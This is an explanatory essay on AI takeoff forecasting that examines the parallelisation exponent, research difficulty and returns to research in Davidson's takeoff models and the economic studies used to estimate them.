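One way to estimate such a number is to compare past software progress with the number of researchers who produced it. Suppose cumulative research effort, measured in researcher-years, doubled while software became 2.4 times better. That is about 1.25 doublings of software for one doubling of effort. Those researchers were already working in parallel and duplicating one another's work, so the 1.25 would include the penalty, and multiplying it by 0.7 would count the same loss twice. The right product would be 1.25, and the loop would accelerate.

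The other way is to apply the exponent to each past year's research first, add up the results, and compare software progress with that smaller total. The 1.25 would then exclude the penalty, and 0.875 would be correct.

In terms of the idea production function, 1.25 in the first case is r, the returns to research. To keep λ at 0.7, a modeller would then have to raise k to about 1.8, so that λ × k is still 1.25. In the second case, 1.25 is 1/β, so the difficulty exponent β is 0.8 and r, which equals λ/β, is 0.875.

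The model overview in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* doesn't make clear which comparison the 1.25 is based on. It would therefore be a mistake to cite 0.875 as evidence that the software feedback loop fizzles, or 1.25 as evidence that it doesn't, without first checking what the estimate includes.

The full model's forecast depends much less on whether the product is above or below 1. During takeoff, the world also makes more and better chips, spending on AI rises, and AI takes over more research tasks. All of these can speed up research even if software alone could not sustain the acceleration. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that in the model, the world can usually run ten billion AIs able to do every cognitive task less than two years after the first such AI, because hardware and software improve so quickly around that time.

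### A case for a much harsher penalty

In late 2023, with Davidson's encouragement, a reviewer of the report published five arguments for expecting AI to arrive later than the model predicts. One was that the default exponent of 0.7 is far too high. The reviewer pointed out that the playground cites a study of machine learning to support this default, but that the study's own estimates are between 0.02 and 0.13.

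The reviewer also gave reasons to expect AI research to be unusually wasteful. Rival companies each put a full team on the same inventions, so much of the work is redundant even if they all succeed. The United States and China duplicate each other's efforts for national security reasons. Fashionable technologies also attract investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones and fund companies that will never produce anything new.

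The reviewer tested the exponent's effect by lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 in the playground and leaving every other setting at its best guess. This delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter made the same change under other settings and found a delay of two years on the playground's aggressive settings and three on the settings they preferred. The reviewer agreed that the five-year delay applies only to the best-guess settings. On the aggressive settings, AI can do everything by 2027 with the exponent at 0.7, which leaves less time for a delay to build up. On the conservative settings, the delay is longer than five years.

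The commenter said they hadn't realised how sensitive the model was to the exponent, but the delay is also surprisingly short. With the exponent at 0.1, multiplying research input by a thousand only doubles the pace of research, yet full automation arrives just five years later. One reason must be that the exponent applies only to research, so developers can still spend more on training runs, with no penalty on the computing they buy.

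The five-year figure also has a problem that the discussion didn't raise. The reviewer changed λ and kept k at 1.25, but the two values together have to fit the historical record. If research input grows at a steady rate, software grows at λ times k times that rate. Cutting λ to a seventh of its value with k fixed therefore implies that software should have improved only a seventh as fast in the past. Someone who believes that λ is 0.1 has to explain the progress that happened, and the obvious way is to raise k sevenfold, to 8.75. The product is then 0.875 again, and the stripped-down loop slows down just as gently as before relative to the growth of the total.

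The exponent would still matter after that correction, because even with k raised, a sudden jump in research input would produce a much smaller jump in the pace of research. But the playground test combines a harsher penalty with less productive research in general, and the lower productivity probably accounts for some of the five years.

The reviewer expected AI research to be especially wasteful because of competing firms, secrecy and investors who don't know what they are doing. The commenter objected that these are common in many industries, so they don't show that AI should have a lower exponent than research elsewhere. The reviewer accepted that these factors aren't unique to AI, but maintained that a boom this large attracts more bad investment than usual. The commenter granted this but doubted it would change the overall conclusion much.

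### Davidson's reply

Davidson said that the reviewer might be right about the penalty, but gave two reasons for thinking the argument weaker than it looked.

When Davidson chose how fast research investment would grow, he considered how quickly the number of people in the field could grow and left out rising salaries. This affects comparisons with studies that measure research by its cost. If a field doubles its spending and salaries rise by 25%, it can employ only 1.6 times as many researchers. If λ is 0.7 for people, research becomes 1.4 times faster, but an economist who looked only at spending would infer an exponent of about 0.47. The extra loss comes from higher pay, so it shouldn't count against a model whose inputs are people.

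His other reason was that a growing field hires less able researchers, which doesn't happen when an AI system is copied. He therefore expected the penalty for AI to be milder, but acknowledged that the penalty he used might be too small.

He added that a harsh penalty makes the arrival of AI researchers more dramatic in one respect, because developers could avoid the penalty by running fewer copies at a higher speed. Making researchers fifty times faster is worth about three times as much as having fifty times as many if λ is 0.7, but more than thirty times as much if λ is 0.1. A lower exponent means that the penalty has held human research back more, and AI could partly escape it.

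This is a good argument, but the 2023 model can't represent it. The model raises total research input to the power λ, whether the input has grown because there are more researchers or because each of them works faster.

### Speed-ups that count as extra staff

Another comment on the review objected to this feature. Suppose AI automates the coding in a research project, and coding takes up half of the research cycle. The laboratory has the same staff as before, but they now work twice as fast. No new people have joined who could duplicate work or add to meetings, so a penalty for parallel work shouldn't apply, but the model applies one as though the laboratory had doubled its staff.

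At the default of 0.7, the model treats this doubling of speed as a 1.6-fold gain. That error is noticeable but perhaps not serious in a model with so many rough assumptions. At 0.1, the same doubling makes research only 7% faster, and having everyone work ten times as fast makes it only 26% faster. Neither duplicated work nor coordination could explain such small gains. The model's results therefore become less reliable as the exponent gets lower, and the reviewer's five-year delay comes from a very low exponent.

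Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments, which could justify penalising speed. But the loss from waiting depends on how much computing they have for experiments and how long each one takes. A single exponent forces this loss to equal the loss from adding people, and there is no reason why it should.

A second commenter took a similar objection further. They argued that giving every researcher a brilliant assistant is different from hiring more researchers. They added that once AI systems do research on their own, they can share knowledge almost instantly and without errors, so a large group of them might be more like one giant researcher than many separate ones.

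The reviewer replied that this might remove inefficient communication within a team, but that Microsoft and Google wouldn't merge their AI systems, and neither would Apple and Huawei, so their researchers would keep duplicating one another's work. The reviewer added that assistants might speed up progress without changing the penalty.

The point about rivals is sound, and better communication within a company can't remove the loss it describes. But the remark about assistants amounts to accepting the first objection. If assistants make research faster without affecting the penalty, their contribution belongs outside the exponent. The Full Takeoff Model puts it inside, so it understates how much AI assistance would help during the years when people still do part of the work. Those years make up most of the takeoff that Davidson set out to measure.

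### The models that followed

Davidson's later models are narrower. His 2025 analysis with Eth for Forethought covers only the software feedback loop. It uses r, the returns to research, so the question of whether an estimate of r already includes the parallelisation penalty arises at the start.

His simulation with Houlden from the same year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also begins when AI can fully automate AI research. It represents the size and speed of the new workforce separately, replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. If λ is 0.7 and applies only to the number of researchers, effective labour speed initially jumps to about 320 times that of the old workforce. Treating the same AI systems as 900 human-speed researchers, as the 2023 model would, gives a jump to only about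 117 times.

The simpler models start with full automation of AI research, so they can't be used to estimate how long it takes to get there from AI that does a fifth of the world's cognitive work. The 2023 model was built to estimate that time.

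## How the value of the exponent is estimated

Economists estimate λ by comparing how much research people did with how fast technology improved. Their estimates run from 0.02 to more than 1. At 0.02, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up research by about 15%, while at 1 they would speed it up a thousandfold. Differences in the data explain some of this disagreement. It is also hard to distinguish crowding losses (λ) from the rising difficulty of the problems (β), because researchers and technology have usually grown together.

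### Why steady growth reveals only a ratio

In a hypothetical field, the number of researchers quadruples every decade while the technology doubles, growing steadily at about 7% a year. The field's whole history can be explained either by a λ of 1 and a β of 2 or by a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.8.

| | λ = 1, β = 2 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrupling the researchers multiplies the growth rate by | 4 | 1.74 |
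| Doubling the technology level divides the growth rate by | 4 | 1.74 |
| Growth rate after another such decade | 7% | 7% |
| Growth rate just after a sudden tenfold increase in researchers | 70% | 18% |

One economist might think that researchers never get in each other's way but that problems become much harder, while another thinks that crowding makes researchers much less productive and that problems become only somewhat harder. Another decade of growth at the same rate would not settle the argument, because their predictions differ only for a sudden increase in research effort, which is the case that matters to a takeoff forecaster.

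For growth to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers and g_A the growth rate of technology, this means

λ·g_L = β·g_A, or λ/β = g_A/g_L

In the invented field, g_A/g_L is one half, so every pair of exponents with λ/β equal to one half fits. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. Steady growth is therefore enough to estimate r, but not λ separately.

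Jones and Williams fitted a growth model to post-war US data, with technology measured as the number of product designs. Matching the data requires a β of about 0.14 if λ is 0.25, and about 0.54 if λ is 1. The ratio of λ to β is about 1.84 in both cases.

An economist could separate the two exponents if the number of researchers changed sharply while the level of technology stayed roughly constant. Without such an event, they can use small irregularities in how the two series grew, compare places that do different amounts of research at the same time, or assume a value for λ.

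The irregularities usually contain little information for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the number of useful observations is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of research effort and technology. For the United States between 1948 and 2014, the correlation between the number of researchers and productivity is 0.974, so 67 years of data provide only about three useful observations.

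### National productivity and computer chips

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and Van Reenen, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that research is getting harder. It compares research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

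Because chip density grew at a steady rate, this history can't determine λ. If λ is 1, the larger workforce does 18 times as much effective research for the same percentage gain, so ideas have become 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.7, they have become 7.6 times harder to find, and if λ is 0.4, only 3.2 times.

For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors assumed that λ is 1 and found a β of about 3.1. Multiplying both exponents by 3/4 gives a λ of 3/4 and a β of about 2.3, which fits the long-run trend in productivity equally well, so that trend can't be the reason for choosing 3/4 over 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses nearly the same pair, with a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4.

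Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both exponents from the same US data. They measured technology by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The best fit had a λ of 1.33, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. But the standard error was 0.82, so the data are compatible with any λ from 0 to almost 3.

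They also refitted the model 100 times to resampled data, and in 6 of these runs λ was negative, which would mean that hiring researchers slowed progress. They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all. They argue that anyone who believes it did needs independent reasons.

The exponent is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear which researchers to count. Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. They wanted to include the falling price of artificial light as another case, but left it out because too many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs. Critics have argued that other reasonable choices would change the findings, especially for computer chips.

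### Comparing industries

Jones and Williams used a different method to estimate λ. They wanted to know whether an economy does too much research or too little, which depends partly on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. So they looked at studies of whether industries that spend a larger share of their output on research also have faster productivity growth. Because these studies compare different amounts of research effort, their results don't depend only on a shared upward trend.

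Jones and Williams took 0.3 as a cautious reading of those studies. An industry that spends one more percentage point of its output on research then has productivity growth 0.3 points higher. US businesses spent about 2.2% of output on research, and productivity grew by about 1.25% a year. Raising spending from 2.2% to 3.2% is an increase of 45%, and raising growth from 1.25% to 1.55% is an increase of 24%. Dividing the second by the first gives a λ of about 0.53. In symbols:

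λ = ρ·s/g

Here ρ is the 0.3 from the industry studies, s is research spending as a share of output, and g is productivity growth.

Jones and Williams treat the result, about 0.5, as a plausible lower bound, partly because official statistics probably miss a good deal of research and s should therefore be higher. Including government research raises s to 3.1% and the estimate to 0.74.

The figure was not considered reliable enough to build into the model, so results were shown for every λ from 0 to 1 instead. An industry with better opportunities has good reason to spend more on research, but its productivity might have grown faster anyway, so comparing industries could make research look more effective than it is. The formula also describes fairly small differences in spending, so it is a weak guide to what would happen if an industry did fifty times as much research.

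### Patents and the average of many studies

A 1992 study by the economist Samuel Kortum found a much lower value, about 0.2, using patents to measure new ideas. Jones and Williams doubted it, partly because his model differed from theirs and partly because the number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. If research grows for decades without a matching rise in patents, a statistical fit will give a low λ whatever the researchers achieved. Firms may have patented a smaller share of their inventions. Erdil and colleagues add that changes in patent law can affect the number of patents without any change in research.

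But other research also supports a low figure like Kortum's. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined estimates from many studies and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up research by about 15%, and a thousandfold increase makes it about four times as fast.

Sequeira and Neves found that estimates of λ tend to be higher in studies that measure effort by research labour and in those that use instrumental variables, a technique for separating the effect of research from other influences. Estimates tend to be lower in studies that cover only rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals are more likely to publish some results than others.

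An average over such different studies is hard to apply to an AI laboratory. Still, 0.2 comes from a broad survey, so a forecaster who uses 0.7 needs a reason to disregard it.

One possible reason is that economists estimate the two exponents together. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018), by the same two economists, surveys estimates of φ, which measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones, and finds that it is high, though below 1. Since β is 1 − φ, a high φ means a low β, which the literature combines with a low λ. Jones and Williams get a similar fit when they set λ at 0.25, which requires a φ of 0.86.

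When effort and technology rise together, a fit that underestimates λ will tend to underestimate β too, because the ratio λ/β has to match the historical record. The two averages may therefore partly reflect the same error. Nobody has shown that they do, but treating the high φ as independent confirmation of the low λ would be unwise. Combining the λ of 0.2 with a β from another study would also be a mistake. With a β of 0.14, it gives returns to research of about 1.4, but with the β of 3.1 that Bloom et al. found for the US economy, it gives about 0.06.

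### Machine learning

The lowest estimates come from machine learning, the field closest to the subject. The Full Takeoff Model's reviewer took the range of 0.02 to 0.13 from Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 study of the field. With those values, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 1% to 9%.

The economist Matt Clancy describes Besiroglu's method in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the different people who published papers on a topic. He measured progress by results on standard tests, such as how accurately a program classifies a fixed set of images. He had 56 such measures for computer vision alone. The number of authors rose steeply, but progress on the tests did not visibly speed up.

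The number of authors is a poor measure of effort in a field that has suddenly become popular. Suppose the number of authors rises tenfold, but most of the newcomers are students or work on applications, so the number of people trying to improve the best methods only doubles. If the true λ is 0.5, progress becomes 1.4 times faster. Someone who counts authors will attribute that gain to a tenfold increase in researchers and infer a λ of 0.15.

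Progress on a standard test has to slow down eventually, however many people work on it, because a program can't classify more than 100% of images correctly. Unless the statistical model allows for this, additional researchers may appear to achieve nothing, and the estimate of λ will be too low. On the other hand, researchers also had more and more computing power for their experiments during these years. If that helped, some of the progress attributed to additional researchers came from the computing power, and the true λ is lower than the estimate.

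Besiroglu also co-wrote the 2024 survey with Erdil, which returns to computer vision. It again counts authors, but measures progress by the amount of computing a program needs to reach a given level of performance. That amount halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The central estimate of λ is 1.41, with a 90% range of 0.29 to about 6. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice the highest of the 2020 estimates.

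The higher figure is no more reliable. Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of progress to work with, so they began with a deliberately vague assumption about λ, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7, and adjusted it to fit. The data narrowed that range, but a central estimate above 1 still depends heavily on the starting assumption. They did the same for three other kinds of software, and each range for λ was too wide to be of much use.

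### A chess program

Stockfish, a free chess program, provides better data. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other on a platform called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. They tracked progress using about 255 measurements of the program's strength made between 2013 and 2024. They converted strength into efficiency by counting a gain of about 100 Elo rating points as equivalent to doubling computing speed.

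Testing activity rose and fell over those years much more independently of the program's strength than US research did of US productivity, so the two exponents can be estimated separately. The estimates were 0.39 for λ, with a standard error of 0.08, and 0.48 for β. If testing had no effect, evidence this strong for a nonzero λ would appear in only about 1 in 250 cases. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and predicted the rest, it did only slightly better than a model with λ fixed at 0. They call the evidence weaker than they would like.

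Of all these studies, this one comes closest to the workings of a single software project. But a test is an experiment that runs on computers, and Fishtest can complete twice as many tests without more people proposing changes. The estimate of 0.39 is therefore better evidence about the returns to running more experiments at once than about the returns to adding researchers. If the developers couldn't think of good changes fast enough to keep the additional computers busy, doubling the number of researchers might have achieved much more than doubling the number of tests did.

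Erdil and colleagues also worry about cause and effect. People may do more testing when they expect a new idea to work, which would make testing look more productive than it is, or when progress has stalled, which would make it look less productive. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only through the amount of testing, but they looked for such a factor and didn't find one.

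### Universities and national research systems

If large research groups suffer heavily from crowding, one might expect them to produce less per person than small ones. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reviews eight relevant studies. Most use data envelopment analysis, which compares each institution with those that get the most output from similar resources, to work out whether it would be more efficient at a different size.

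The results are mixed. A study of economics research at British universities found constant returns, meaning that doubling the resources about doubled the output. A study of Dutch economics and business research found that returns varied with each university's specialisation. Studies that also counted teaching found roughly constant returns at English and Australian universities and decreasing returns, on average, at American ones. Two comparisons of countries mostly found increasing returns, although the United States was an exception in the one on economics research.

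AI Impacts suggests that an organisation might become more efficient as it grows and then less efficient beyond a certain size. No single exponent could describe that pattern, since λ would have to be above 1 for small organisations and below 1 for large ones.

These studies have the advantage of looking at organisations rather than whole economies, and their results appear to support a mild penalty. But they measure output by papers, citations and patents, and a count of papers doesn't reveal duplication, which is one of the main reasons to expect a λ below 1. If two departments solve the same problem independently, they produce two papers, and both are counted. The studies also compare universities that grew to their present size over decades, so they can't show what would happen to a department that suddenly became ten times larger. AI Impacts also warns that effect sizes are not comparable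 from one study to another.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table sets out the numerical estimates. The university studies are missing because they give only the direction of the effect.

| Evidence | Measure of effort | Measure of progress | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (Erdil and colleagues) | Research spending divided by earnings | Productivity | 1.33, standard error 0.82 |
| US industries (Jones and Williams) | Share of output spent on research | Productivity growth | At least 0.5 |
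| Average of many studies (Sequeira and Neves) | Varies | Varies | 0.2 |
| Machine learning (Besiroglu) | Number of authors | Test results | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Stockfish (Erdil and colleagues) | Tests per day | Chess strength, as efficiency | 0.39, standard error 0.08 |

The estimate of λ probably depends most on how economists measure effort. An estimate based on spending includes the losses from higher salaries and weaker recruits as well as the loss from working in parallel, which may be why studies that measure labour directly tend to find higher values. Errors in measuring effort also tend to lower the estimate, because they add variation in measured effort that is unrelated to progress.

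The scale used to measure technology affects β but not λ. At a given level of technology, researchers who raise a chess program's rating twice as fast also raise its efficiency twice as fast, so λ is the same on either scale. β differs because it describes how growth changes as the level rises. Counting patents or papers instead can change the estimate of λ, since a larger workforce may produce more of them but make each one less valuable, either by duplicating others or by publishing minor results.

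The estimate also depends on whether it covers a single organisation or a whole field. Rival firms often do the same work in secret, so an estimate for a field includes waste that one well-run laboratory could avoid. An estimate for one laboratory can also be too low if it ignores outside research. Suppose a laboratory gets half of its improvements from its own staff and half from research that others publish. If it doubles its staff and they lose nothing by working in parallel, its overall progress becomes only 1.5 times as fast, because the published half stays the same. Ignoring the outside research would then give a λ of about 0.58, although the true value for the laboratory's own work is 1.

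The delay between research and results also makes λ hard to estimate. A researcher hired this year may not produce a useful result for several years, so a study that compares each year's effort with the same year's progress will tend to find little connection between them. Averaging over decades avoids this problem, but effort and technology usually rise together over such long periods, which makes λ hard to separate from β.

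Reverse causation could bias the estimates in either direction, as Erdil and colleagues point out in the case of chess. Instrumental variables are meant to correct for it, and can also reduce the error from badly measured effort. Sequeira and Neves find that studies using them tend to report a higher λ, which hints that reverse causation lowers the estimates overall. If those studies chose their instruments well, the simpler methods overstate the penalty.

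### The increase that a takeoff model needs

A takeoff model requires an estimate of what happens when one organisation suddenly has fifty or a thousand times as many researchers, which none of these studies measured. US research effort grew by about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014. Even the 18-fold increase in chip researchers took more than four decades and was spread across many companies, which had time to train people, divide up the work and create new specialities.

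Small changes are also a poor basis for predicting large ones. Exponents of 0.4 and 0.7 give similar results when a laboratory doubles its staff, and an economist with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other, but for a thousandfold increase the results differ by a factor of eight. Even a precise estimate for a doubling would apply to a thousandfold increase only if λ stays the same over that range, and AI Impacts' review gives some reason to doubt that it does.

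The chess estimate is the closest match, because it concerns one project whose effort changed from month to month. But it counts tests rather than researchers, and the project never became a thousand times larger within a few months. The industry comparisons measure the right kind of output, improvements in productivity, but they cover only modest differences in spending between industries. Besiroglu studied the right field, but his author counts are weak evidence of what a leading laboratory could do with more staff.

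A better estimate would come from a laboratory that multiplied its research staff without changing its computing power or methods, and measured its progress before the problems became noticeably harder. With human staff, the result would still include the time newcomers need to learn the work, which AI copies might largely avoid. Experiments with AI agents could remove that difference, though they raise questions about how similar the copies are.

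### Where 0.7 and 0.4 come from

No study in the table produced the value of 0.7 that Davidson's 2023 model uses. The model's website cites Besiroglu, whose reported estimates are far lower, so the reviewer's complaint was justified. Davidson replied that his figure applies to people rather than money, and that adding copies of an AI system doesn't lower their quality. Both are good reasons to choose a higher λ than a study based on spending would suggest.

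It is less clear whether they justify a figure as high as 0.7. Suppose λ is 0.2 for spending and 0.7 for workers of constant quality. Doubling the budget would then speed up research by 15%, the same as adding 22% more labour of constant quality. Both values can be right only if a laboratory that doubles its spending gets just 22% more useful labour. Salaries rise in a boom, and late recruits may be less able, but this is a very large loss for those two effects to explain. Errors in measuring effort might account for some of the rest.

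The best published support for a value near 0.7 is the comparison of industries, which gives about 0.5 or 0.74 depending on whether one includes government research. That range doesn't favour 0.7 in particular, and nothing suggests that Davidson derived his figure from it. In practice, the choice of 0.7 reflects a judgement that the penalty is real but moderate.

The value of 0.4 has even less evidence behind it. The respondent in the discussion of the slow corporations deliberately chose it as a harsh value and thought it came from studies of software engineering, but named none. The Stockfish estimate is almost the same, which may be a coincidence. The literature also contains harsher values. The average that Sequeira and Neves found is half as large, and Besiroglu's reported range is lower still.

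Forecasters chose the values 0.4 and 0.7 rather than measuring them, and the evidence is too weak to rule out exponents well below 0.4 or close to 1.

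## When automated research speeds up and when it slows down

Whether the software feedback loop speeds up depends on the size of the parallelisation exponent, λ, relative to the difficulty exponent, β. Even with a harsh parallelisation penalty, where extra AI researchers add little to the pace of research, the loop can keep going if the remaining problems get only slightly harder.

### The condition for acceleration

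The idea production function gives the growth rate of software:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·L^λ·A^(−β)

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that every software gain goes into running more of them. Doubling the software level then doubles the number of researchers, so

L = c·A

where c depends on how many chips the laboratory has. Substituting c·A for L gives

(dA/dt)/A = θ·(c·A)^λ·A^(−β) = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

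Neither θ nor c changes as research proceeds, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of software multiplies it by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 0.7, the result depends on β as follows:

- If β is 0.5, the growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling of software, and the loop accelerates.
- If β is 0.7, the growth rate stays constant.
- If β is 0.9, the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling, and the loop fizzles.

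A laboratory with ten times as many chips has a larger c, so if λ is 0.7, its software improves five times as fast at any given software level. But c doesn't affect λ − β, so buying chips once can't turn slowing progress into accelerating progress, though continually adding chips might.

Forecasters usually state the condition in terms of r, the returns to research, which equals λ/β and is above 1 when λ is larger than β. When r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, and a workforce that has also doubled finishes it in the same time. In Forethought's toy example, r is about 0.63 for the loop in which each doubling took three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 for the loop in which each took one and a half times as many.

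The value of r determines whether the loop speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up also depends on λ. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, r is 2 and the growth rate rises by 32% with each doubling of software. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is still 2, but the growth rate rises by only 7% with each doubling.

### Does a harsh penalty imply a fizzle?

Steady past growth is enough to estimate r without knowing λ. If software has improved threefold each year while the number of researchers has doubled, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Anyone who accepts those figures should expect the loop to accelerate once AI does the research, however large they think the parallelisation penalty is.

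The result is different if a forecaster holds β fixed and lowers only λ. The table compares the two cases, with r fixed at 1.4 in one and β at 0.5 in the other. Each entry is the change in the growth rate when software doubles.

| λ | r fixed at 1.4 | β fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +22% | +41% |
| 0.7 | +15% | +15% |
| 0.4 | +8% | −7% |
| 0.1 | +2% | −24% |

If r is held fixed, a harsher parallelisation penalty makes the acceleration gentler but never reverses it. If β is held fixed instead, a harsher penalty can make the loop fizzle, which happens once λ drops below 0.5.

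Which case applies depends on why the forecaster lowered λ. If she decided that human researchers get in each other's way more than she used to think, the case with r fixed applies, because she must also lower β to fit the same historical record.

Or she may expect AI researchers to duplicate each other's work more than humans did, perhaps because copies of one system tend to have the same ideas. She can't use past trends to check this, since humans did the research. But the problems are presumably as hard for AI systems as for people, so β should stay the same. If λ was 0.7 for humans and r was 1.4, then β is 0.5, and automated research would slow down if λ for AI researchers were below 0.5.

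The r that applies to AI researchers is the human r multiplied by the ratio of the AI λ to the human λ. This adjustment can also raise r, for example from 1.4 to 1.7 if AI copies have a λ of 0.85 because they don't become less capable as their number grows.

The same reasoning applies to Trammell's objection, in his article for Epoch AI, that standard growth models assume doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. If λ instead falls once the workforce is larger than any in history, past estimates of r won't reflect the fall, and the loop could slow down even if those estimates suggest it would speed up.

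### Faster and more capable researchers

The analysis so far assumes that every software gain goes into running more copies, which are subject to the parallelisation penalty. But better software can also make each automated researcher faster, and the penalty doesn't apply to gains in serial speed. If software improves fourfold and the gains are split equally, the laboratory can run twice as many researchers, each twice as fast.

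If a is the share of the gains that goes into copies (measured in doublings), the number of researchers grows as A^a and their speed as A^(1−a). Effective labour speed, s·N^λ, then grows as A^(1−a+aλ), and the growth rate of software is proportional to

A^(1−a+aλ−β)

If λ and β are both 0.5 and all software gains go into running more copies, the exponent on A is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the growth rate stays constant. If the gains are split equally between speed and copies, effective labour speed grows as A^0.75, because speed adds 0.5 to the exponent and copies add 0.5 × λ = 0.25. The exponent on A is then 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 19%. With the same equal split, the exponent would still be slightly above zero even if λ were 0.1.

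Gains in research speed can reverse the usual argument that a harsh parallelisation penalty prevents acceleration. Suppose past trends give an r of 0.7, from a period when the number of human researchers grew but their individual speed didn't. If λ is 0.7, β must be 1, so with an equal split between speed and number, the exponent on A is 0.85 − 1 and the loop slows down. If λ is 0.4, β must be about 0.57, so the exponent is 0.7 − 0.57 and the loop accelerates.

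Given the same record of progress, a forecaster who believes in a harsher parallelisation penalty should be the one to expect a foom. She attributes slow research partly to crowding, which faster researchers would avoid. A forecaster who believes in a milder penalty attributes it mostly to problems getting harder, and faster researchers would still face those harder problems.

Greenblatt made a related point when he compared his estimate of r with Davidson's. He said that he hadn't been giving enough weight to improvements in what AI systems can do, and that these seem especially important under a large parallelisation penalty. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose an improvement in research ability is worth as much as doubling every researcher's speed. To get the same benefit by running more copies, a laboratory would need 2.7 times as many if λ is 0.7, 5.7 times as many if λ is 0.4, and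 about a thousand times as many if λ is 0.1.

A modeller who measures software by the number of copies it can support should therefore count such an improvement as more than one doubling, and as two and a half doublings if λ is 0.4.

Running AI researchers faster avoids the parallelisation penalty only up to a point. Speed has to keep rising to sustain the feedback loop, but a given kind of chip can run an AI system only so fast. Faster researchers also spend a larger share of their time waiting for experiments. Gains in ability may last longer, but nobody has a good measure of how much extra speed a better researcher is worth.

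### What past trends suggest about r

Forecasters of the software feedback loop most often start from an estimate based on computer vision, where efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers and, according to Forethought, estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

That figure is easy to confuse with the λ of 1.41 for the same field, but r is much easier to estimate. The top of its range is three times the bottom, compared with about 20 times for λ.

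The table gives central estimates for other kinds of software. The last row is a rough calculation by Eth and Davidson, and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
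| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Most of those people were not trying to invent better algorithms, and Eth and Davidson recommend treating the result with great caution.

Chess is the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1. The higher estimates come from different problems, and several are based on little data, so their greater number doesn't show that the chess estimate is wrong.

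For language models, Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested an r at least as high as for computer vision. A commenter used Greenblatt's figures to make a rougher calculation, in which r depends heavily on what counts as research input. In those figures, software improves 3.5-fold a year, while a developer's research labour grows 1.6-fold and its computing fourfold. r is about 2.7 if labour is the only input, but only 1.5 if computing counts for 40% of input and labour for 60%, because total input then grows about 2.3-fold a year.

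### Adjusting r for a closed loop

Eth and Davidson raise the historical estimates of r because training efficiency leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, and doesn't fully capture new abilities. Correcting for each omission could as much as double r, so their best guess for current AI software is between 1 and 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because a laboratory with fixed hardware can't keep adding computing power to find better algorithms.

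Davidson has also worked through the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve systems after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches physical limits | 1.2 |

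Davidson adjusted his estimate for hardware scale because researchers may have been picking easy improvements at each new scale of computing. OpenAI measured image recognition at a fixed level of performance, which avoids this problem, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. Davidson therefore multiplied his estimate by 9/16.

Davidson's final range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which implies a probability of about 58% that r is above 1. Small changes in the inputs can change whether r is more likely to be above or below 1. For example, he assumed that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of software. He had one line of evidence for 1.7 and another for 2.5, and trusted the first more. Using 1.7 would lower his central estimate of r from 1.2 to about 1.

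Forethought points out that r must eventually fall to zero, when no amount of research can get more out of the same chips. A loop that starts with r above 1 accelerates until r drops below 1, then slows down. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are probably only the first animals intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible.

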